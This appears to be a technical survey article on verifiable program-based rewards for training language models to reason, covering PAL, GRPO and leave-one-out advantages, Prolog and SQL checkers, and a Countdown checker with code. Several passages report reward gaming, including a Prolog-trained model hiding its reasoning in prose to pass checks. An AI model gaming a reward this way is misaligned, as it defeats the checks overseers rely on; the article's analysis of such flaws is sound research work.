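# Verifiable executable programs as reward signals for reasoning in language models

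## Programs, rewards and what is being compared

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On problems that take several steps, a large model usually does better if it writes the steps down before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called this written reasoning a chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. When they put eight worked examples into the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, it beat the best earlier systems on GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. In one of the examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The worked solution calculates that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 + 6 to get 11.

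This kind of reasoning is called free-form chain-of-thought because it has no fixed structure. A constrained program is reasoning written in a restricted formal language, so fixed code, called the checker, can parse, run and score it without a learned model. Developers can use that score as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives scores and becomes more likely to produce what scored well. The score can have separate parts for whether the program parses, runs, obeys the rules of the task and gives the right answer. People who build such rewards hope that these parts will give a denser and more interpretable training signal than the final answer alone. "Denser" and "more interpretable" can each mean two different things, and most of the confusion about these systems starts with that ambiguity.

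### Reasoning as code

Programs were first used to fix arithmetic errors. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in wrong answers and judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. In late 2022, two groups had an interpreter, the software that runs a programming language, do the calculations because it does not make calculation errors.

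In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted OpenAI's code model Codex with examples whose steps are lines of Python. The tennis-ball problem becomes `tennis_balls = 5`, then `bought_balls = 2 * 3`, then a line that adds the two, and the interpreter returns 11. On GSM8K, Codex solved 65.6% of the problems with chain-of-thought and 72.0% with programs. When they replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, it solved 23.1% with chain-of-thought and 61.2% with programs. They also compared 25 chains of thought with their large-number versions, and in 16 cases the wording was nearly identical, so the errors were in the arithmetic rather than the plan.

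Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, got an average gain of around 12 points with much the same method. They argue that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right, while a program can do them all with a loop of a few lines. Arithmetic may not explain the whole gain, though. When they added an external calculator to ordinary chain-of-thought, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs. They attribute the small improvement to the rigid way the calculator had to extract expressions from the text. Writing code may also improve planning, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

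A formal language can also leave out too much. Wei and colleagues prompted for a single equation instead of a chain of thought, but this hardly helped on GSM8K, apparently because the questions were too hard to translate into an equation in one step. PAL and Program of Thoughts both keep the intermediate steps and name variables after things in the question. Gao and colleagues found those names critical. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) treats the two methods as closely related, differing mainly in their prompts, which Program of Thoughts tailors to each benchmark.

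All this work uses programs in prompting, without changing the model's weights, and the method depends on a strong model. When CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion parameters, replaced Codex, Program of Thoughts solved only 8% to 13% of GSM8K. A weaker model has to learn to write useful programs, so the next step was to reward such programs during training. A recent related paper, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), applies reinforcement learning to mathematical reasoning with tools and takes its rewards from a rule-based verifier. The constrained program is simpler than a tool call because the model writes it in one go and the checker runs it afterwards.

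This differs from ordinary code generation, where the program is the product. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presents 164 problems that each ask for a Python function, and judges each function by unit tests, about eight per problem. A function that passes is worth keeping because someone will call it again on other inputs. The tennis-ball program runs once, on the numbers in the question, and exists only to carry the reasoning. Checking only its output is therefore not enough, since the one-line program `answer = 11` would pass without containing any reasoning.

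### Countdown

The rules of the number puzzle Countdown prevent this shortcut, which is one reason to use the puzzle as the running example. The player gets a few integers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a given target. In the version in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), the player must use each number exactly once and can use the result of one operation in the next. Other versions let the player leave numbers unused, so anyone who builds a checker must choose which rule to enforce.

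Take the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10, an instance from *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026). The tempting first move is 2 × 5 = 10, which hits the target and leaves the 3 unused. Adding or subtracting the 3 then gives 13 or 7. Starting with 2 × 3 = 6 is no better, since 6 and 5 make 11 or 1. What works is 2 + 3 = 5, and then 5 + 5 = 10. Written as a constrained program:

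```
a = 2 + 3
answer = a + 5
```

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, chose Countdown to study how language models search because the number of possible paths grows quickly. With N numbers remaining, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs to combine and four operations for each pair, so four starting numbers give 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths. A conventional program can try them all almost instantly, but a language model has to search by generating text.

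Their main experiment is directly relevant to the choice between programs and free-form text. They trained models of 250 million parameters from scratch on half a million problems. One model learned only from clean solution paths and solved 25.73% of new problems. Another learned from whole searches, including dead ends and backtracking, and solved 51.27%, although only about 57% of the searches in its training data reached the target. The two-line program above is a clean solution path. A free-form chain-of-thought could also include trying 2 × 5 and giving it up, which a program limited to the final calculation can't do. This may affect a pretrained model less than one trained from scratch, but it is still a disadvantage to weigh against any benefit from the checker.

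### From imitation to reward

Training usually runs in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model sees problems together with finished outputs and learns to imitate them token by token. For a prompt *x* and an example output *y*, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. For constrained programs this is where the model picks up the language. SFT is a poor judge of answers, however. An output with one wrong digit differs from the example by a single token, and the loss has no term for the fact that the digit ruined the result.

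In the second stage the model makes its own attempts, called rollouts, and the reward determines which ones training encourages. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the case where a deterministic function computes the reward. This is an outcome reward, with a fixed value for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a second neural network trained on people's preferences.

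The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The paper describes R1-Zero, a base model trained by reinforcement learning alone, without SFT. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. SFT is therefore not strictly necessary, at least for a very large model. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the finished R1 on example data before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. This is already a small decomposed reward, meaning a weighted sum of separate checks on one output. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward gaming, in which the score rises but the model gets no better at the task.

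Nothing in the mathematics requires a reward of 0 or 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lets a verifiable reward take any whole value from 0 to *K*. What matters is how rewards become updates. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the standard form of the gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

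The second factor is the direction to move the model's parameters to make output *y* more likely. The first, the advantage, sets how far to move them, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) fits SFT into the same scheme by taking the outputs from a dataset instead of from the model and giving every token a coefficient of 1.

An attempt deserves encouragement if it did better than the model usually does on that problem. The simplest way to estimate "usually" is to sample *k* rollouts for the same problem and compare each with the others:

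$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The leave-one-out advantage is a rollout's reward minus the mean reward of the other rollouts. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) took this estimator from earlier work by Kool and colleagues and applied it to language models under the name RLOO, for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method. Subtracting a baseline makes the gradient less noisy, and keeping a rollout's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate unbiased. The paper's experiments used learned preference rewards, but the formula works just as well with a checker. The paper treats the entire output as one action because the reward arrives only at the end, so all tokens in a rollout share one advantage.

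GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}.$$

Suppose one of four rollouts is correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 otherwise. The leave-one-out advantages are 1 for the correct rollout and −0.33 for each of the others, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. In general, the two methods' advantages differ only in scale. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives that the leave-one-out advantage equals the reward minus the group mean, times *k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of rollouts in the group. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardising the leave-one-out advantage yields exactly the GRPO advantage.

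The scale does matter across problems. With 16 rollouts, GRPO's advantages are about 3.9 times the leave-one-out advantages on a problem with one success and about 1.9 times on a problem with eight, so very hard and very easy problems gain weight relative to those of middling difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning* calls this a difficulty bias and warns of unstable gradients, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect. The choice between GRPO and leave-one-out may matter little in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide by people who have run these methods, rates the gain from leaving one out as modest at reasonable group sizes.

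In practice, both methods commonly penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, as measured by KL divergence, and GRPO also clips updates that would change an output's probability too much at once. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per training step and gave the KL penalty a coefficient of 0.001.

### Measuring the result: pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues estimate it by drawing *n* samples per problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counting the *c* correct ones:

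$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible *k*-sample draws that contain no correct answer. If 4 of 16 samples are right, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 72.8%. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, gives 68.4% for the same data; it is biased, and they advise against it.

Pass@1 is average accuracy. At large *k*, pass@k measures whether the model can find a solution at all, given enough tries. The two can differ widely. Codex solved 28.8% of the programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. Sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are, also affects pass@k. For one Codex model, the best setting was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Training can also raise accuracy without raising pass@k. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the model's most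 frequent answer across many samples but left pass@k unchanged. Comparing two training methods at a single value of *k* can therefore be misleading.

### Two meanings of "dense", two of "interpretable"

A checker for Countdown could, for example, add 0.1 to the reward if the program parses, 0.2 if it runs, 0.2 if it uses each number exactly once, and 0.5 if it also reaches the target. These weights are arbitrary. Here are four rollouts for the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10, with their leave-one-out advantages under an outcome reward and this decomposed reward.

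| Program computes | Result | Outcome reward | Advantage | Decomposed reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2 + 3) + 5 | 10, legal | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| (5 × 3) − 2 | 13, legal | 0 | −0.33 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 2 × 5 | 10, leaves out the 3 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.3 | −0.20 |
| 2 + × 3 | does not parse | 0 | −0.33 | 0.0 | −0.60 |

The outcome reward gives the three failures the same score, while the decomposed reward ranks them. If the correct rollout were missing, the outcome reward would be 0 for every rollout, every advantage would also be 0, and the problem would contribute nothing to the update apart from the penalty terms. The decomposed reward would still give the remaining rollouts different scores. In the first sense of the word, a "dense" reward is a graded one, meaning a single score for the whole output that can take several values between failure and success. More values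 do not guarantee better guidance. The second program in the table is wrong, but its advantage under the decomposed reward is positive, so training makes it slightly more likely.

The second meaning of "dense" concerns which parts of the output each score applies to. The parts of a decomposed reward add up to one number, which applies equally to every token of the program. The 0.5 for (5 × 3) − 2 therefore doesn't show that the multiplication was the mistake. A step-level reward would score each line and apply that score to the line's tokens. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for GRPO that scores the end of every step, normalises the scores over all steps of all rollouts in the group, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Those scores came from a process reward model, a network trained to judge individual steps. A checker that can grade whole outputs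 may not be able to score individual steps without such a model, so a system can be dense in one sense and not in the other.

A decomposed reward is interpretable in the sense that it shows an engineer which check failed. If nearly all programs run but a third of them misuse the numbers, the engineer knows where training is stuck. This helps only the engineer, because only the weighted sum is used to compute the advantage.

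The other claim is that the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached. Wei and colleagues made this claim for free-form text, calling the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, though they added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They found that two of 50 chains of thought that ended in the right answer had reached it by coincidence. A program is more firmly linked to its answer, because the interpreter calculates the answer from the written steps alone. But the program does not record how the model came to write `a = 2 + 3`, or whether it considered 2 × 5 on the way.

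That makes four claims: graded scores for whole outputs, scores for single steps, a reward that shows which check failed, and reasoning that shows where the answer came from. Later sections test them one by one. The baseline throughout is free-form chain-of-thought trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning on an outcome reward. A constrained program with a decomposed reward differs from that baseline in both the form of the reasoning and the form of the reward, so if it performs better, the program format alone might be responsible. Separating the two effects requires a third training run, in which the model writes the same programs but receives a reward only for the final answer.

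## Choosing a program language and writing its checker

A checker can score only what fixed code can compute from the problem and the model's output. In Countdown this covers nearly everything that matters, because the numbers and the target are already machine-readable, each intermediate value follows from the line that produces it, and the rules fit in a sentence. Fixed code can check much less of a word problem. An interpreter can confirm that `2 * 3` is 6, but fixed code can't confirm that the line belongs in the solution, because the fact that Roger bought two cans of three balls is stated only in English. Before choosing a language, a developer has to find out how much of the task's intermediate work fixed code can check.

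*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this varies. Its system uses a language model to translate free-form reasoning into a formal trace, then checks the trace with ordinary code where possible and with further language-model calls elsewhere. Ordinary code handled 80.7% of the checks on calculations in AIME 2025 problems, 62% to 71% in plans for steering a robot through a grid, and 2.8% in CLUTRR, a set of stories from which the reader must infer family relationships. It handled a smaller share of the checks on constraints that a solution must respect: 10.8% on AIME, 36% to 43% on the robot plans and 0.8% on CLUTRR.

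The benefit also varied by task. With the strongest model tested, VeryTrace beat the best rival prompting method by 19 points on the robot plans and by 3 points on AIME (one problem out of 30), but it gained nothing on CLUTRR. A decomposed reward for a task like CLUTRR would come almost entirely from a language model's judgment, the kind of reward DeepSeek avoided for reasoning tasks because of reward gaming.

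### Four languages and what a checker can establish in each

| Language | What fixed code can establish | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic subset of Python | Each line parses and runs; which inputs went into each value; the final value | Whether the calculation fits a problem stated in words |
| SQL | The query is valid; its tables and columns exist; how far the returned rows overlap with the right ones | Whether the query means the same as the question |
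| Prolog | The program loads; the query finishes in time and returns a number; the program contains rules of its own | Whether the facts and rules describe the problem |
| VeryTrace traces | Each step relies only on earlier ones; stated calculations are right; formal constraints hold | Whether a deduction in words follows; whether the translation is faithful |

The arithmetic subset of Python allows assignments and the four basic operations, but no loops, function calls or imports. Every program in it finishes, and none can alter the machine it runs on. With so few constructs, the checker can also trace any value back to the input numbers it came from, which would be hard in full Python.

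SQL is the standard language for querying databases. A database engine rejects a query that has bad syntax or refers to a missing table. The answer is often a list of rows, so unlike a single number, it can be partly right. In *Reinforcing Code Generation*, Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025) used this feedback to train SQLCoder-7B, an open model, on 2,961 questions about athletes and their medals. The training data contained the right answers but no example queries. Exact matches rose from 31.49% to 49.83% of test questions, and the share of queries that failed to run fell from 25.43% to 14.71%. After the same training, a second model, CodeGemma, also wrote fewer queries that failed to run, but its exact-match score did not improve, so a reward can teach a model to write queries that run without teaching it to write correct ones. Kulkarni and Srikumar acknowledge that the method assumes a query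 is correct if it returns the right answer. When the answer is a small count, a wrong query can easily return it by accident.

A Prolog program consists of facts and rules. For example, the rules `b :- a.` and `c :- b.` mean "b holds if a does" and "c holds if b does". Given these rules and the fact `a.`, the Prolog engine can derive `c`. The program describes the problem and the engine does the deduction. Prolog is attractive for auditing because every derived claim can be traced through a chain of rules. The checker can also inspect the program's text, for example to see whether it defines any rules or just states an answer.

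VeryTrace's language is closer to an annotated chain of thought. A state $s_t$ records the current value of each variable. A step takes a set of premises $P_t$, updates the state and makes a claim $\varphi_{t+1}$:

$$\sigma_t(\mathrm{type}_t, s_t, P_t) = (s_{t+1}, \varphi_{t+1}).$$

The type determines how the system checks the step:

- COMPUTE gives an expression and the value it is supposed to have. Ordinary code evaluates the expression and compares.
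- ASSUME brings in a premise from the problem's context. A language model judges whether the context supports it.
- DEDUCE applies a named rule, such as "A implies B, and A is true, so B is true". A language model judges whether the claim follows. A loose category called direct deduction takes whatever fits no other rule.
- CONCLUDE states the final answer, and a language model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims.

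In a COMPUTE step, the model writes the value itself, so the checker can identify which step has an arithmetic error. In Python, the interpreter calculates the value. This prevents arithmetic errors, but it also means the checker can provide less feedback on individual steps for training.

Only COMPUTE steps, formal constraints and the references between steps have a checker in the strict sense. Zhong and colleagues use the whole system to send errors back for up to five rounds of repair, not as a reward. On solutions to GSM8K problems from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning, the system accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones, which a reward based on it would penalize. A proof assistant such as Lean can also check deductions mechanically, but only after someone has stated the problem formally.

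### What a restricted format costs

The first drawback of a program is that it leaves less room to search, because it has no obvious place for the abandoned attempts that helped Gandhi and colleagues' small Countdown models.

Recent experiments on output formats suggest that pretrained models incur a similar penalty. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models the same questions with and without requiring answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The formats included a field for reasoning, so the models could still write out their steps. All six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points when software did not enforce the format. Of 144 comparisons, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 a significant gain.

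Software can enforce a format through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the grammar:

$$p_{\text{constrained}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}].$$

Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and that enforcing it, which overrides the model's own choices, lowered accuracy by another 1.6. The more likely cause of the drop is that the models wrote less. The formatted answer was shorter in 71% of about 110,000 pairs, by a median of 162 tokens, and right answers turned wrong most often where the format changed the length most. Letting the model answer freely and reformat in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. A hidden scratchpad before the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11.

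Stronger models seem to lose little from format requirements. In the same study, three recent closed models gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points from unenforced formats. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested one JSON schema on two Anthropic models. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every condition, while the smaller Haiku lost 36 points, even though all its output parsed. Delaying the structure until after the reasoning recovered 80% to 87% of the loss for weaker models. The loss in smaller models is a problem for anyone training one to write programs.

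*Constrained Decoding* (2026) appears to reach a different conclusion about enforcement. It reports that constrained decoding consistently beats unconstrained decoding when the prompt and the expected format match, although reasoning inside JSON can still trail free-form reasoning. The scoring rules may explain much of the difference. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer even if the output broke the format, which left little room for enforcement to raise scores. Enforcement could raise scores when the checker gives no credit to unparseable programs, but it would also make the parsing check useless as a training signal, since every program would pass.

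None of these experiments trained a model in the format, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to code, where the constraints can encode correctness. PAL's gains on GSM8K show that exact arithmetic can be worth the space a program takes up. The advice to leave room for free-form reasoning before the program still holds.

Translating the problem into the program language can also introduce errors. One of Kulkarni and Srikumar's questions asks how many years passed between an archer's first and most recent "International" medal. The word describes the level of the competition, but a model can mistake it for a tournament's name and filter by that name. The database has no such tournament, but the query is valid and runs, so only comparing its result with the known answer exposes the error.

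A translator that has seen the reasoning may leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates. VeryTrace partly guards against this by using one language-model call to extract the facts and constraints from the problem alone, and a second to translate the reasoning. Using two calls instead of one raised accuracy from 88.44% to 94.67% on 150 robot-planning problems but lowered it from 70.67% to 69.33% on CLUTRR.

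### Training models to write Prolog

Rare languages add another problem, because a model has seen few examples of them in pretraining. Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues tried to make up for this with reinforcement learning in *The Interpreter as Teacher*; *From Reasoning to Code* (2026) is their longer account of the same work. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on GSM8K. Each output contained free-form reasoning, a Prolog program and a query, and the checker ran the program and query with a five-second limit. The smallest model solved nothing without a worked example in the prompt, and with one it reached only 0.13 after 1,000 training steps.

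The correctness part of their reward was:

- +1 for the right answer
- −0.1 for a timeout or no output
- −0.5 for a syntax error
- −1 for a program that runs and gives a wrong answer

Pennino and colleagues penalised syntax errors more than timeouts to favour programs that run, but the penalty for wrong answers works against that aim. If a running program is right with probability *p*, its expected reward is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. That is better than a syntax error only if *p* is above 0.25, and better than a timeout only if *p* is above 0.45. When *p* is below 0.45, an endless loop has a higher expected reward than a real attempt at the problem. Separate format rewards could add up to 1.625, but a program can earn those whether or not it works. There is no sign that the models learned to exploit this, but it is easy to avoid.

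The results for the 7-billion-parameter model after 1,500 steps, as pass@4 on GSM8K, were:

| Training | No example in prompt | One example in prompt | Average output length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.637 | 0.814 | – |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.667 | 0.672 | 41 in both cases |
| Same, plus length reward | 0.780 | 0.856 | 228 and 359 |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 0.882 | 0.893 | 313 and 338 |

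With an example in the prompt, ordinary GRPO made the model worse. Its outputs shrank to about 41 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning before the program. Pennino and colleagues call this "reasoning contraction". The drop was larger on GSM-Symbolic P2, a set of GSM8K-style questions with two extra clauses each, where the score with an example fell from 0.588 to 0.201. They then added a bonus of 1 for a reasoning section of roughly 90 to 130 tokens and removed the KL penalty. With both changes, the score on those harder questions reached 0.717.

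They blame the contraction on the KL penalty, which they think kept the model too close to its starting point. Their figures support this only in part. The starting model scored 0.814 with an example, so staying close to it should have kept the score near 0.814. Adding the length reward while keeping the penalty raised the score from 0.672 to 0.856, and then removing the penalty added only 0.037. Without an example, the two changes had about equal effects. They report no run that removes the penalty without adding the length reward, so the cause of the contraction remains unclear.

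They also trained the model on Lisp, another uncommon language, where removing the KL penalty made almost no difference. They suggest that the model had seen more Lisp than Prolog in pretraining and so needed to change less. But before training, the model did worse in Lisp than in Prolog without an example (0.572 against 0.637) and about equally well with one. Scarce pretraining data is a plausible reason for the model's poor Prolog, but this comparison does not establish it.

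Some of the published failures have problems that running the program can't reveal. One program has to work out the daily feed for 20 chickens that each eat 3 cups a day. It multiplies 20 by 3 and then by 24, with the comment that a day has 24 hours. It loads, runs and returns a number, but the number is 1,440 cups instead of 60. Another program calculates nothing, since it consists of the single fact `shoe_budget(104)` and a query that reads the number back.

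In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) looked more closely at whether the reasoning ends up in the program. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,750 GSM8K problems, using four prompts and three rewards. The simplest reward combined correctness with syntax and format checks. Another added similarity to a reference program and a score for Prolog structure, which they cut to a fifth if the program just assigned a number as the answer. They counted a program as structurally valid if it defined at least one rule or fact besides the required `solve` and contained at least one arithmetic constraint.

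The most accurate setup, which used the simplest reward, solved 89.87% of the validation problems, but only 1.60% of its programs were structurally valid. The model had worked out the answer in ordinary language, in the free-form section that protects accuracy, and used Prolog only for the last calculation. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking and describe a trade-off between accuracy and auditability. When the prompt required every number in the problem to become a named Prolog fact, over 90% of programs were structurally valid, but accuracy was only 62% to 74%.

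One setup offered a better compromise between accuracy and structure than that summary suggests. With a prompt that told the model to review its reasoning before writing the code, the richest reward gave 87.73% accuracy and 91.47% structural validity, only two points less accurate than the best setup. Both figures come from sampling up to 20 programs and keeping the first that returned a number, which requires no knowledge of the right answer. With a single try, the gap was much larger, 72.00% against 85.33%. Most of the accuracy lost with structured programs therefore came from programs that returned no number, and a system that can retry can avoid most of that loss.

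The study also compared GRPO with SFT on the same data. The best SFT result was 79.20%, but SFT used hyperparameters chosen for GRPO, which may have lowered its score. On the official GSM8K test set, the best Prolog model reached 80.21%. That comparison includes no free-form run of the same 3-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show whether writing Prolog helped or hurt. While preparing the data, Mellgren and colleagues ran every reference program and found 14 wrong answers among GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, which would cause a checker to reject correct programs.

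### A checker for Countdown

Countdown avoids most of these difficulties. Python is common in pretraining data, the problem needs no translation, and the target number serves as the answer key. One checker for problems with three or four numbers works in five steps.

1. **Extract.** The checker takes the text between the last pair of answer tags. Without such a pair the output scores 0.
2. **Parse.** Python's `ast` module turns each non-empty line into a syntax tree. Each line must be a single assignment to a plain variable name.
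3. **Evaluate.** A small interpreter walks through each tree. It accepts numbers, variables that already have a value, a leading plus or minus sign, and the operators +, −, × and ÷. Anything else is an error, as is division by zero.
4. **Track the inputs.** Along with each value, the interpreter keeps a count of the numbers that went into it.
5. **Compare.** The final value is that of the variable `answer`, or of `final` or `result`, or failing those the last assignment. The numbers behind it must match the given numbers exactly, and the value must lie within 0.00001 of the target, a tolerance that allows for rounding in division.

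Steps 3 and 4 fit into one short function:

```python
import ast
from collections import Counter
from operator import add, sub, mul, truediv

OPS = {ast.Add: add, ast.Sub: sub, ast.Mult: mul, ast.Div: truediv}

def evaluate(node, variables):
    """Return an expression's value and a count of the numbers it used."""
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value, Counter([node.value])
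    if isinstance(node, ast.Name):
        return variables[node.id]
    if isinstance(node, ast.UnaryOp) and type(node.op) in (ast.UAdd, ast.USub):
        value, used = evaluate(node.operand, variables)
        return (-value if type(node.op) is ast.USub else value), used
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPS:
        left, used_left = evaluate(node.left, variables)
        right, used_right = evaluate(node.right, variables)
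        return OPS[type(node.op)](left, right), used_left + used_right
    raise ValueError("outside the language")
```

The whitelist is safer than Python's built-in `eval`, which would run whatever the model wrote. It also excludes the power operator, which can turn a few characters into a number large enough to stall the checker.

The tracking matters because a program can reuse a number without writing it twice. For example, given the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10, a program could compute `a = 2 + 3` and then `answer = a + a`. The result is 10, and a checker that only searched the text for repeated numbers would find none. The counts show that the final value used 2 and 3 twice each and never used 5.

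Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their weighted sum:

$$R = 0.05\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{parse}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{exec}} + 0.20\,r_{\text{numbers}} + 0.50\,r_{\text{target}}.$$

The five parts of the formula can't vary independently, because the checks are nested. A program can't run unless it parses, or use its numbers legally unless it runs, and this checker gives credit for the target only if the numbers are legal. The usual scores are therefore 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 and 1, and the score shows only how far the program got through the checks. An illegal program that hits the target scores 0.30, the same as one that misses it.

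Here are three programs written by a model trained with this checker:

| Numbers | Target | Program | Value | First failed check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44, 19, 35 | 98 | `a = (44 + 19) + 35` | 98 | None | 1.00 |
| 95, 11, 56 | 28 | `a = (56 - 11) + 95 - 9` | 131 | Numbers: 9 is not available | 0.30 |
| 83, 78, 1, 39 | 82 | `a = (83 - 78) + 39 - 1` | 43 | Target | 0.50 |

All three depart from the format the prompt requested, which was one operation per line with a last line that sets `answer`. The model settled on a single line that assigns the whole expression to `a`. The checker accepted this because the evaluator handles nested expressions and falls back on the last assignment. The scores still correctly measure the arithmetic, but without named intermediate results, an overseer has less to read. To enforce the one-operation rule, the checker would also have to require that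 both sides of an operator be a number or a variable.

The other departure is that the checker requires a solution to use every number, while the task statement only requires it to use each number at most once. For the last problem in the table, `answer = 83 - 1` gives 82 and is correct under the task statement, but the checker gives it 0.30. That is less than the 0.50 it gives to the program in the table, which is wrong under either rule. The solution 83 + 1 − 78 ÷ 39 satisfies both rules but is much harder to find. Training on this reward would push the model away from an answer that the task allows. Neither departure causes an error message, and the surest way to find them is to write test programs from the task statement and the prompt before looking at the checker's code.

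The tracking could restore some room for search. If the checker counts only the numbers used to compute the final value, it does not penalize a line such as `t = 2 * 5` whose result is never used, so a program could contain abandoned attempts. This search would be awkward, though, because the interpreter runs only after the model has finished. The model would have to work out the value of `t` itself to know that the attempt had failed.

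### Reward ladders in other tasks

Other developers have used similar staged rewards for ordinary code, with a higher reward for each stage a program reaches. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) trained a model on competitive programming problems and added credit for printing any output, because about a quarter of the failures in its benchmark printed nothing. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) rewarded speed as well as correctness. A correct program's score depends mainly on how much of the speed gap between a plain baseline and an expert's version it closes, with small bonuses for beating the baseline and for matching the expert.

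| Outcome | Countdown | Secure code (Sijwali and Saha) | SQL (Kulkarni and Srikumar) | Performance code (Jing and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program found | 0 | 0 | −100 | −0.05 |
| Does not parse or compile | 0.05 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Parses but fails to run | 0.15 | 0.2 | −100 | 0.05 |
| Runs, wrong result | 0.30, or 0.50 with legal numbers | 0.4, or 0.6 if it prints something | 1, plus up to 100 for overlap with the answer | 0.10 |
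| Passes some tests | – | 0.6 + 0.4 × share passed | – | 0.10 |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1,101 | 0.15 to 1.26 |

The ladders differ most in how much reward they give failed programs. A legal but wrong Countdown program gets half the full reward, so a model that always writes one averages the same score as a model that solves half the problems and produces nothing usable on the rest. In the secure-code ladder, a program that prints something and passes no tests gets 60% of the maximum. The highest-scoring failed programs in the SQL and performance ladders get less than 10% of the maximum. Jing and colleagues also guarantee that every correct program scores higher than every failed one, by giving slow but correct programs at least 0.15, just above the 0.10 for wrong output.

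GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so multiplying all the rewards in the SQL ladder by a thousand changes nothing. Kulkarni and Srikumar sampled only two queries per question. When the two rewards differ, each lies one standard deviation from the mean, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. A bonus of 1,000 for an exact match therefore has the same effect as a bonus of 1, and only the order of the outcomes matters. With the leave-one-out advantage, the same ladder would produce advantages of over a thousand.

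The secure-code figures in the table are only part of that reward. Sijwali and Saha multiply them by 0.6 and add 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for risky patterns. In their evaluation, with 20 prompts per model, Bandit found no risky patterns in any program. The security score therefore added the same 0.4 to every program's reward, even when the program did not parse.

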